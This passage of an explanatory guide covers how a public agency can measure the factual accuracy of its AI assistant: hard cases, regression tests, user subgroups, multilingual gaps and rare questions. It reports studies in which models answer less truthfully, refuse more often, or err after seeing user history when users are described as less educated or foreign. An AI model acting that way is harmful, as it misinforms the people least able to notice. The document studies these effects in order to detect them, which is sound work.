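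Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score in the suite, but the older model scored five points higher on the grounding test. That test most closely resembles the work of the agency's assistant, which works from supplied pages.

### Hard cases

A representative sample is an inefficient way to tell two versions of a model apart. The current model gets about 20 of 1,000 common English questions wrong. A new version with a quarter fewer errors would get 15 wrong, and luck could easily account for a difference of five. On 1,000 questions that the current model gets wrong half the time, the same proportional improvement would mean 125 fewer errors.

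OpenAI builds a hard evaluation set from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. For each new model, it reports how often a response contains any error and how often a response repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and a significant one on the second. The improvement was largest at the settings where the model answers fastest and reasons least.

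A model may avoid the old error and make a new one, so the measures can move by different amounts. Repeated errors can also fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two versions each get 10% of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. If the agency collects 100 questions that the incumbent got wrong, the candidate will get only about ten wrong and look far better. A set built from the candidate's errors would make the incumbent look better by just as much. Any OpenAI model whose conversations supplied flagged errors is at the same disadvantage on a set that includes those errors.

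Running the incumbent again helps a little, because some of its errors were random, but its consistent errors remain. A fairer method is to select hard questions with models that are not in the comparison. For the FACTS test of recall, Cheng and colleagues tested candidate questions on five openly available models and kept only those that all five got wrong. None of the five was among the commercial models they later ranked.

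OpenAI expects error rates on the flagged conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on flagged prompts, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. These relative improvements could be larger, smaller or absent on the unflagged questions that make up most traffic.

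OpenAI's figures for disallowed sexual content show how much results can differ between difficult and representative evaluation sets. On deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's policy 5.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.2%. In the roughly representative sample, the forecast rates were 0.05% for GPT-5.5 and 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase that OpenAI counted as statistically significant. Rates on the difficult set were some 70 to 110 times higher and did not show this increase.

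### Past failures as regression tests

Programmers keep a test for every fault they fix, so they notice if it returns. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) by checking new models against those found in earlier testing periods. An agency can do the same with wrong answers. Each entry needs the question, the pages the search retrieved, the wrong answer, the corrected reference and, if known, the cause.

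Staff have already worked on the questions in the regression tests, so the share passed is not an error rate. A good version should pass nearly all of them, and each failure deserves individual attention. One run per test is often too few. If an old error still appears in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and the agency would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. It can reserve that many runs for errors that would make someone lose money or miss a deadline.

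### Paraphrases and repeated runs

Two assistants can have the same 3.4% error rate but fail in different ways. One always fails on the same 3.4% of questions, while the other has a 3.4% chance of failing each time someone asks any question. A person who asks once faces the same average risk from both. But if four people ask the same question, the chance that all four get a correct answer averages 96.6% with the first assistant and 87% with the second. The remedies also differ, since a fixed error often comes from a confusing or missing page, while an erratic one may respond to a change of settings.

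In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. For each prompt, they calculated the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, would all be right. If five of the six are right, that chance is one third. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' chances, so a single wrong answer in 24 runs lowers the score from 100% to 33%.

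The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the family measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every run had to be right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on prompts it never got right, since it scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when four runs of the same prompt all had to succeed.

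Whether a model failed one prompt only weakly predicted whether it failed the others in the same family. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three prompts together accounted for 11. A regression test that uses only the original wording can therefore pass even though the model still makes the error when the question is worded slightly differently.

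An agency should not expect gaps this large in its own results, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Some variants also changed the correct answer. The agency could use both variants that keep the correct answer and variants that change it. For example, "What's the online fee to register a company?" and "How much is it to set up a company on the website?" should both get £100, while the same question about applying by post should get £124.

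A few hundred questions, drawn at random from the representative sample, are enough for this check. The extra runs do not count as extra questions, because six answers to each of 500 questions carry less information than one answer to each of 3,000. The confidence interval therefore has to treat each family as a unit, which Kelly and colleagues did by repeatedly resampling whole families.

### Wrong references

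All these measurements depend on correct reference answers. After Haas and colleagues removed duplicates and balanced the topics, they checked the remaining SimpleQA questions against their sources. They corrected or removed those with conflicting sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, any figure from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct. The F1 score of one unchanged model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted, changed as follows.

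| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before the source checks | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Conflicting sources resolved, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Conflicting sources resolved, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Acceptable ranges added | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Easiest questions removed | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Cleaning the references raised the score by 4.4 points. Haas and colleagues then removed questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which reversed most of the gain.

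Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. If 2% of the agency's reference answers for common questions were wrong, a perfect assistant would appear to have a 2% error rate, the same as the incumbent's. A candidate that corrected real mistakes could look worse than the incumbent. Staff should recheck a reference answer whenever the incumbent and the candidate contradict it in the same way.

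One person's answer is a poor reference even on easy material. Kelly and colleagues had four people solve each of 315 starter prompts without tools, and individual answers were right 80% of the time. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the prompt. The team discarded prompts that fewer than three of the four people solved, then audited the remaining 251 families of prompts and their variants. They still dropped 115 families for faults such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task.

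### Facts that change

A reference answer can also be right when someone writes it and wrong a month later. Builders of public tests mostly avoid this problem. For the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people all judged its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The recall test allows questions about changing facts if they state a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

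The agency cannot follow them, because people ask about payment rates and deadlines. It can store a source page and a review date with every reference, and flag the reference whenever the page changes. It can also save a copy of the official pages from when staff wrote the references, and have both versions search that copy with the system date set to match. This keeps the comparison fair, but the agency still needs a smaller test on the live pages to catch an outdated search index.

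### Leakage, tuning and private questions

If questions and their answers appear on the public web, a later model may learn them in training, and high scores then partly reflect memory of the test. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes 3,513 public questions, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, holds further private ones. The recall test has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions, the search test has 890 public and 994 private, and the image test has 711 public and 811 private. Kaggle runs every evaluation, so model developers do not handle the private questions.

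The FACTS score averages the two halves. If a model gained 20 points on the public half by memorising it, its combined score would rise by ten. Separate scores would show the gap between the halves. Kelly and colleagues published a smaller share, 112 of their 544 prompts, chosen so that models rank in nearly the same order on them as on the full set.

An agency has no reason to publish its questions, but it sends them to a vendor each time it tests a model through the vendor's service. If the judge also runs there, the vendor also receives the reference answers. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on the questions or the answers.

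Staff can also overfit without any leak, by adjusting the prompt until the model correctly answers the questions it had failed. Suppose they try ten prompts that all have a true error rate of 3.4%, each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions. The lowest of the ten measured rates will typically be about 2.5%, by luck alone. Choosing the best of several settings has a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra gave each score as the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Such scores do not predict how a service will perform at one fixed setting, though they may fairly describe what the model can do.

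Teams usually protect the evaluation set by splitting its questions at random into a development half and a held-out half. Staff can study the development half as much as they like. They run the held-out half only when a candidate model is ready for a release decision, with the exact settings users will get, and do not read individual failures until after that decision.

### Refreshing the set

Even a well-guarded evaluation set becomes outdated as models improve and traffic changes. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* notes that the original SimpleQA questions were hard for GPT-4. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on the cleaned version rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. If rare questions grew from 8% to 12% of the agency's traffic and common ones fell to 86%, the incumbent's weighted error rate would rise from 3.4% to 3.9%, even if its answers stayed the same.

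Replacing the whole set at once would break the link with earlier results. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across its system cards, because its datasets and graders change, and reruns older models for each new card instead. The agency could follow this schedule:

| When | What the agency changes | How it keeps results comparable |
|---|---|---|
| An official page changes | The references that depend on it and the saved copy of the page | Reruns both versions on the affected questions |
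| Every week | Adds newly confirmed errors to the regression tests | Reports each test by name, with no average |
| Every quarter | Replaces the oldest third of each stratum and updates the traffic shares | Runs the incumbent on the old and new sets |
| Every year | Replaces hard cases that both versions always get right | Numbers the new edition and starts a new series of scores |
| A candidate is ready | Nothing until the decision | Gives both versions the same questions, references, weights and judging procedure |

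Questions that leave the held-out half move to the development half, where staff can finally read the failures.

Running the incumbent model on both the old and new sets each quarter prevents the common mistake of comparing error rates from different sets of questions. Suppose the incumbent's error rate is 3.4% on the old set and 4.0% on the new one, because people have started asking about a new benefit. A candidate with an error rate of 3.7% on the new set looks worse than the incumbent when compared with last quarter's 3.4%, but it makes fewer errors on the same questions.

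## Covering different groups of users

The agency's evaluation set includes 1,000 questions in languages other than English, and the incumbent answers 20% of them wrongly. Suppose that slice contains three languages:

| Language | Questions a day | Incumbent's error rate | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| Romanian | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Somali | 200 | 40% | 80 |
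| All three | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

Somali speakers get wrong answers at twice the rate reported for the slice that includes them. Separate slices would reveal this, but each one needs its own questions, reference answers and raters, so the agency has to choose which groups to separate.

### Which groups need their own slice

A group needs its own slice of the evaluation set if there is a specific reason to expect a different error rate, or if wrong answers would do its members more harm. Language is usually the first difference to consider, because models learn from far more English text than, for example, Somali text. Dialect matters too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) lists earlier studies in which models did worse on tasks in African American Vernacular English than in standard American English, including logic and mathematics tasks.

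People who are less fluent or have less schooling may word their questions in ways the search software handles badly, and they may find it harder to notice a wrong answer. Disability can affect both how people ask and what they ask about. Someone who dictates will send transcription errors, and someone who types with a switch may send only three words. Both may be asking about disability benefits, which have complicated rules.

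Evaluation sets need slices by location for questions whose correct answers differ across a border. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied throughout the UK. Twenty-two questions are enough to show that this error happens, but not how common it is.

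An evaluation set can miss errors that affect only some groups of users. For example, prescriptions carry a charge in England but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. About 84% of the UK's population lives in England, so an answer that gives only the English rule is right for most people who ask, and it may match a reference answer written by someone in London. Evaluators can write each such question in three versions, one naming England, one naming Scotland and one naming no place. For the third, the model should explain the difference or ask where the person lives.

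### Three causes of a gap

Two groups can have different error rates because they ask different questions, because they word the same question differently, or because the model's answers depend on information it has about the user, and each of these causes needs its own test.

| Possible cause | What the test keeps the same | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | The style, by rewriting everything in plain English | Which group's questions the assistant receives |
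| Different wording | The meaning and the correct answer | The language, dialect or fluency |
| What the model knows about the user | The exact words of the question | The description of the user, or the earlier conversation |

To separate the first two causes, the agency could have translators put its 200 sampled Somali questions into plain English. If the error rate fell from 40% to 10%, the language would account for 30 points. The incumbent's error rate on questions that people ask in English is about 3%, so seven of the remaining ten points would come from the questions themselves, perhaps because more of them concern immigration status. A model better at Somali would reduce the 30 points, but reducing the other seven might require clearer pages on immigration status.

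Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) isolated wording in a similar way in *Lost in Translation*. They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at several levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 openly available models. Each dimension of fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, was scored from 1 to 4, and one extra point on a dimension raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but their replies did reflect weak vocabulary and organisation in the prompts. These were writing tasks graded by a judge that agreed only moderately with people, so the size of the effect on factual accuracy is unknown.

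If an assistant uses retrieval, the search may also be at fault. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which typing errors substantially reduced search accuracy. The agency should therefore record which pages the search returns for each version of a question. If it finds the right page only for the fluent version, a better language model may not close the accuracy gap.

### The same question with different user descriptions

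Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran the best-known test of the third cause in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about school science, placing short invented biographies before the questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less truthful when the biography described someone with little education or limited English than when there was no biography.

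Those biographies mixed who the user was with how the user wrote. One began "I come from small village in Russia, not much school there". A further experiment kept the language and hobbies nearly identical and varied only education and country. These are the shares of science questions answered correctly:

| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
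| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by at most four points for the first three descriptions and by 26 points for the less educated Iranian. If an agency reported results by education and country separately, it would see two moderate gaps and miss that nearly all the harm fell on one combination of the two. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, even the educated American's, so comparing results to those with no biography exaggerates the effect of low education. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies, but it fell two to three points on the science questions with another set of biographies of less educated people.

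Some of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals. Across both question sets, it declined to answer 11% of the time when the user biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. An agency that counted only false statements would miss these refusals.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested are now more than two years old. They also acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. Later studies changed the design, so they only partly test the original findings.

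*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) added ten different personas to questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. The accuracy of the leading models varied by at most 0.8 points between personas. The accuracy of smaller models changed much more. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, while AfriqueQwen 14B lost about five or six points with every persona. These results are some evidence that the leading models have become less sensitive to personas, at least on one subject.

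Kearney and colleagues used real conversations instead of biographies. They placed 8,011 chats by 1,396 people, whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record, before questions on medicine, law, politics, salaries and eligibility for US government benefits. The benefit questions included all the information needed to decide eligibility. Both models they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave significantly different answers to different groups, in some areas on more than half the questions.

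With so many conversations, however, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Averaged over all the questions in an area, the shifts plotted for gender and ethnicity are no larger than about 0.1 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. Larger shifts on single questions could cancel out in that average. The study measured the consistency of answers, not their correctness, and used medical and legal questions selected because the models were unsure about them.

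If an assistant remembers earlier chats, an agency should also test it with and without a user's history. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for factual questions that a model answers correctly without the history and wrongly with it. They also had small models play learners asking a larger model about facts they did not know. The learners' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had the user's history. All the models were small, and nobody has shown that human learners would lose as much accuracy. The agency should also count the answers that history corrects, because counting only the new errors would make random variation look like harm.

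A practical test for the agency could use 200 questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, and put each one after several descriptions of the user, all written in the same plain English. The descriptions should include details people really mention, such as "I left school at 15" or "I moved here last year". One should be neutral ("I have a question about payments") to show the effect of adding any text at all. Age, disability or residence can legitimately change what someone is entitled to, so questions where they matter belong in a separate test with a reference answer for each description.

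### Results across languages

Published multilingual results are often averages, which can hide a low score in one language. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of a standard multiple-choice exam in 42 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. An average of 94% over 42 languages could mean 95% in 41 of them and 53% in the last. Anthropic also warns in the same document that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

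*ECLeKTic* (Google Research, 2025) separates knowing a fact from being able to state it in another language. It uses facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and asks about them in that language and in the others. "Overall success" is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the original language and the other one. The transfer score counts only facts that the model knew in the original language. *ECLeKTic* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.6% on overall success and 77.0% on transfer. Dividing the first by the second implies that the model knew about 68% of the facts in their original language and got almost a quarter of those wrong when asked in another language.

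Much stronger models have appeared since, and the test also requires models to answer from memory. The agency's assistant receives the relevant page, so it has to read English and answer correctly in Somali. That is probably easier than recalling an obscure fact, but the agency still has to test it.

The broadest study of assistants in everyday use is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, but largely because of poor sourcing, so that figure does not measure factual errors.

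The study found misrepresentation in every language and territory it tested, though not necessarily at the same rate. Different journalists graded the answers in different countries, so a gap between two countries could reflect stricter grading, worse answers or both. An agency faces the same difficulty with its Polish and Somali raters. It can have bilingual raters grade some answers in both languages and check whether their standards match.

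### Translated or locally written questions

Translating the same English questions into each language makes scores easier to compare across languages. But the translated questions cover what English speakers ask, and their wording is usually tidier than what users write. A Somali speaker might use the English name of a benefit in a Somali sentence, or ask whether money sent to relatives affects a claim, a question that may not be in the English set.

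Questions written by Somali speakers give a better estimate than translated questions of the error rate Somali speakers will encounter, but they are less suitable for comparing the model's accuracy in Somali and Polish, because one community's questions may be harder. An agency that can afford only one kind should use real questions from its logs, since its first duty is to know how often it misinforms people. It can then translate a few hundred questions in each direction to find the cause of any gap in accuracy between the languages. A second translator should check each Somali translation, because if the meaning has changed, the assistant can be marked wrong for correctly answering the question it received.

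### How many questions a group needs

The 95% margin of error for an error rate p measured on n questions is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A uniform sample of 3,000 questions would contain about 60 from a 2% group. With p = 20%, the margin for that group is 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 680 questions from the group. A uniform sample would need about 34,000 questions to include that many, so the agency samples this group separately.

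The 1,000 questions in other languages give an overall error rate with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Only about 200 of them are in Somali, so the Somali error rate of 40% has a margin of nearly 7 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,020 Somali questions. The logs would supply them within a week, but if two people each spend five minutes checking every answer, the labelling would take 170 hours of work by people who read Somali and know the benefit rules.

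Testing combinations of groups takes many more questions. Three languages, two levels of education and four nations make 24 slices, which need more than 16,000 questions at 680 each. More slices also create more chances of a false alarm, which the release gate has to allow for. Most agencies will have to choose a few combinations that they have a specific concern about.

### Partial pooling

For groups with too few questions, statisticians often use partial pooling. It moves each group's measured rate towards the average of all the groups, and it moves small groups further because their rates are less reliable:

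pooled estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

The weight w is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. It is close to 1 when the group has many questions, so that the group's own rate dominates, and close to 0 when the group has few. This prevents some implausible conclusions from small samples. If a language has a true error rate of 20% and only ten sampled questions, there is an 11% chance that all ten answers will be correct, giving an observed error rate of zero.

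The same calculation can hide a real problem. Suppose the true error rate for Somali is 40%, and the agency had labelled only 20 Somali questions and found eight wrong answers, while the average over all languages was 20%. If it assumes that error rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of about 5 points, w is 0.17 and the pooled estimate for Somali is 23%. With 200 questions and the same share of wrong answers, the estimate rises to 34%. If the agency instead assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, even 20 questions give 33%.

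The result depends heavily on an assumed or estimated spread, and a handful of languages is too few to estimate it well. Pooling also makes changes between versions look smaller. With w at 0.17, a ten-point rise in the measured Somali error rate raises the pooled estimate by less than two points. The agency should publish the raw count (8 wrong out of 20) beside the pooled figure and treat a large difference between them as a reason to label more questions. It could also pool Somali only with other languages that have little text online, which are more likely to have similar error rates.

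### Groups without labels

Evaluators can see what language a question is written in, but usually not the user's education or whether they have a disability. An agency may have no legal or ethical reason to record these for everyone who asks about a benefit, and guessing them from the text is intrusive and inaccurate. Suppose less fluent users get wrong answers 20% of the time and everyone else 3%. If only 70% of the users a classifier marks as less fluent really are, that group's measured error rate will be about 15%. Even if the classifier labels all the unmarked users correctly, the measured gap will be 12 points instead of the true 17.

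Recruiting people is often better. The agency could ask disability organisations and adult education colleges to find 100 paid volunteers who agree to state the relevant facts about themselves. Each would ask seven questions about their own situation. Volunteers may be more confident than other users, so their error rate is only a rough guide to the group's. The 700 questions are also not fully independent, because each person has one writing style and one set of circumstances. If the correlation between answers to the same person is 0.1, the 700 questions give as much information as about 440 questions from different people.

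An optional survey at the end of a chat is cheaper, but people who give up halfway won't see it. The agency should put anyone who doesn't answer in a separate "unknown" slice. If it drops them and the assistant served many of them badly, the results for every group will look better than they should.

### Equal rates, a floor or no worsening

Even with perfect measurements, people disagree about what a new version owes each group. Suppose the agency has two candidates:

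| Version | Error rate in English | Error rate in other languages | Gap | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 3.1% | 20% | 16.9 points | 1,700 |
| Candidate A | 1% | 19% | 18 points | 680 |
| Candidate B | 4% | 14% | 10 points | 2,100 |

Someone who wants equal error rates will prefer B, which comes closest. They can argue that a public agency owes everyone correct information, and that without pressure for equality the gap may last indefinitely. But an agency can also equalize error rates by making the English answers worse, which helps nobody. Also, if one group asks harder questions, its error rate may stay higher even when the model handles both languages equally well.

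A floor sets a minimum standard for every group, such as no more than 15% wrong answers. Only B meets this standard. A floor protects people from a service that is too unreliable to use, but using it as a release rule can leave every group worse off. If A were the only candidate, rejecting it would leave speakers of other languages with 20% wrong answers instead of 19%, and English speakers with three times as many wrong answers as A would give them.

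Under a rule that no group may get worse, A passes and B fails. This rule is the easiest to defend to users, because nobody loses by the change. But it allows existing inequality to continue, and its result depends on how finely the agency divides its users. A's 19% error rate could combine rates of 6% in Polish, 20% in Romanian and 50% in Somali. A would then pass if the agency treats the three languages as one group, but fail if it reports them separately, because the Somali error rate has risen by ten points.

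The agency can reasonably use the rules for different decisions. It can use "no worsening" to choose between two versions, with a margin for sampling error and with Somali as its own slice. It can use the floor to decide whether the assistant should answer a group at all. The incumbent already fails the floor in Somali, so the agency should send Somali questions to staff now, without waiting for a candidate.

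## Covering rare kinds of questions

The agency's assistant gets 15% of rare questions in English wrong, but those questions are rare for different reasons. Some concern a subject that few people have heard of. Others combine circumstances that seldom occur together, and a new version that improves on obscure subjects may do no better with these. Staff could sort the slice into six kinds:

| Kind | Example | What makes it hard |
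|---|---|---|
| Obscure subject | "Does the scheme for former slate workers affect my payments?" | Very little text mentions it |
| Unusual combination | "I'm 17, I care for my brother and I get a bursary. Can I claim?" | No single page covers the case |
| Very recent fact | "Does the rate announced this morning apply to me?" | The search may return yesterday's page |
| False premise | "How do I renew my claim in January?", when claims need no renewal | A cooperative answer repeats the mistake |
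| No answer in the sources | "When will you decide my appeal?" | Related pages make a made-up answer sound plausible |
| Early error in a long conversation | "So if I give my son £2,000 I'll qualify?", after the assistant has misstated the savings limit | The new answer builds on the old one |

Combinations of circumstances are the hardest kind to cover because there are so many. If five independent circumstances each apply to one person in ten, all five will apply in one question in 100,000, or one question every other day for this agency. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs, so staff can cover every pair with a fairly small set of questions. That set will still miss errors that occur only when three circumstances combine.

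Questions about very recent facts have to be written on the day. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports daily tests of this kind from 9 to 22 February 2026, in which models with web search answered questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. The agency could write ten questions whenever a rate changes and put them to both versions within the hour.

### False premises and unanswerable questions

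On *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, every model made factual errors both on questions with a false premise and on confusingly worded ones. The Arabic model Allam had performed comparably to GPT-4o on an earlier, more general test, but its factual hallucination rate on *HalluScore* was 69%. A false premise can also misdirect the search that runs before the model writes its answer, since the software may look for the wrong thing if the user gets a name wrong.

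The reference answer for a question with a false premise should state what the assistant has to correct. If a user asks how to renew a payment that doesn't need renewing, "You don't need to renew" passes and "Your renewal form is in your online account" fails. Each of these questions also needs to be paired with one whose premise is true, such as a question about a payment that people do have to renew. Otherwise, an assistant that disputed every premise would get full marks.

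Unanswerable questions should also be paired with answerable ones, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get full marks. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models 204 questions about a metric that was not in the document they were given. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% for not inventing evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, and Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%.

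The agency can make its own pairs with little effort. Staff take a question whose answer is on a single official page and run it twice, once with the page in the search index and once with the page removed. The assistant should answer in the first run and say that it cannot find the answer in the second. Somebody has to check that no other page contains the answer.

Questions about made-up benefits need no research, but they would make the assistant look more careful than it is when asked about real, obscure ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question using a set of 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about artworks and papers that did not exist. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made more errors on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest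 that this is because an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess could be right, while an invented paper leaves none.

### Why rare facts are harder

Early studies showed that models do worse on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) related a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. Mallen and colleagues (2023), with their PopQA test, and Sun and colleagues (2024), with their Head-to-Tail test, compared accuracy on questions about popular and obscure subjects. The usual explanation was that models lacked the capacity to store facts that appeared only a few times in training.

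That explanation no longer fits the leading models well. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, checking separately whether each model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the text, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Each model answered every question eight times.

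Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Answering at once, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. When they could reason before answering, they failed on 11% or 12%. Rare facts accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show for the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap |
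|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

The scoring rule exaggerates the contrast between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model usually gets at least one of two questions right, but as recalled only if it usually gets all four right. If success on the four were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% per question would mean that the model recalls 85% and 63% of facts, so a gap of seven points would become a gap of over 20. The four questions concern the same fact, so they are not independent, and the real gap per question is probably between seven and 21 points. This doesn't affect the finding that rare facts are harder to recall, because the rule was the same for rare and popular facts.

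*Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google Research's August summary (Calderon and Yona, 2026), concludes that future gains may come more from better use of what models have already stored than from bigger models and more data. The study covers only Wikipedia, where even the least viewed subject has an article, so it provides little evidence about a scheme that appears on only one government page.

The agency's assistant reads official pages, so it depends less on recall, but its reasoning setting may still matter. If the candidate is the same model with reasoning switched off to save money, accuracy may fall most on rare questions, since reasoning added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 to its recall of popular ones. More reasoning is not always better, though. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues measured hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8%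 at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

The direction of a question can also affect whether a model recalls a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Official pages usually name a benefit and then list its conditions, whereas people describe their circumstances and ask which benefit they can get, so the evaluation set needs both forms. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal this problem, because the models chose the right option at least about as often when the order was reversed.

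### Long conversations and web search

Most factual tests consist of single questions, but *HalluHard* uses conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After each answer, another model writes a follow-up question from the conversation so far, and each conversation ends after three answers. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming, where the judge looks for software packages and functions that do not exist. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each field except programming and checked up to five claims per answer.

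The judge searches for the cited source and reads its full text where possible. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates below are much higher than the share of false statements. On about 120 claims from research conversations, the judge agreed with two human checkers 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

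These are the hallucination rates from February 2026, for two models that newer ones have since replaced:

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| the same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| the same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

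Search lowered both averages substantially but raised two of the eight rates, GPT-5.2's in law and Opus 4.5's in programming. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm, because both could be chance. The rate in law rose by 2.1 points, and with at most 1,500 claims per rate, chance could produce a difference of 3.4. The rate in programming rose by 3.3 points, and with 600 answers, chance could produce a difference of 5.

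Other figures make search look far more effective. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search on Google's FACTS tests. But the two FACTS tests use different questions, so the gap between the scores does not measure what search adds. *HalluHard* is better evidence of search's effect because its opening questions are the same with search on and off.

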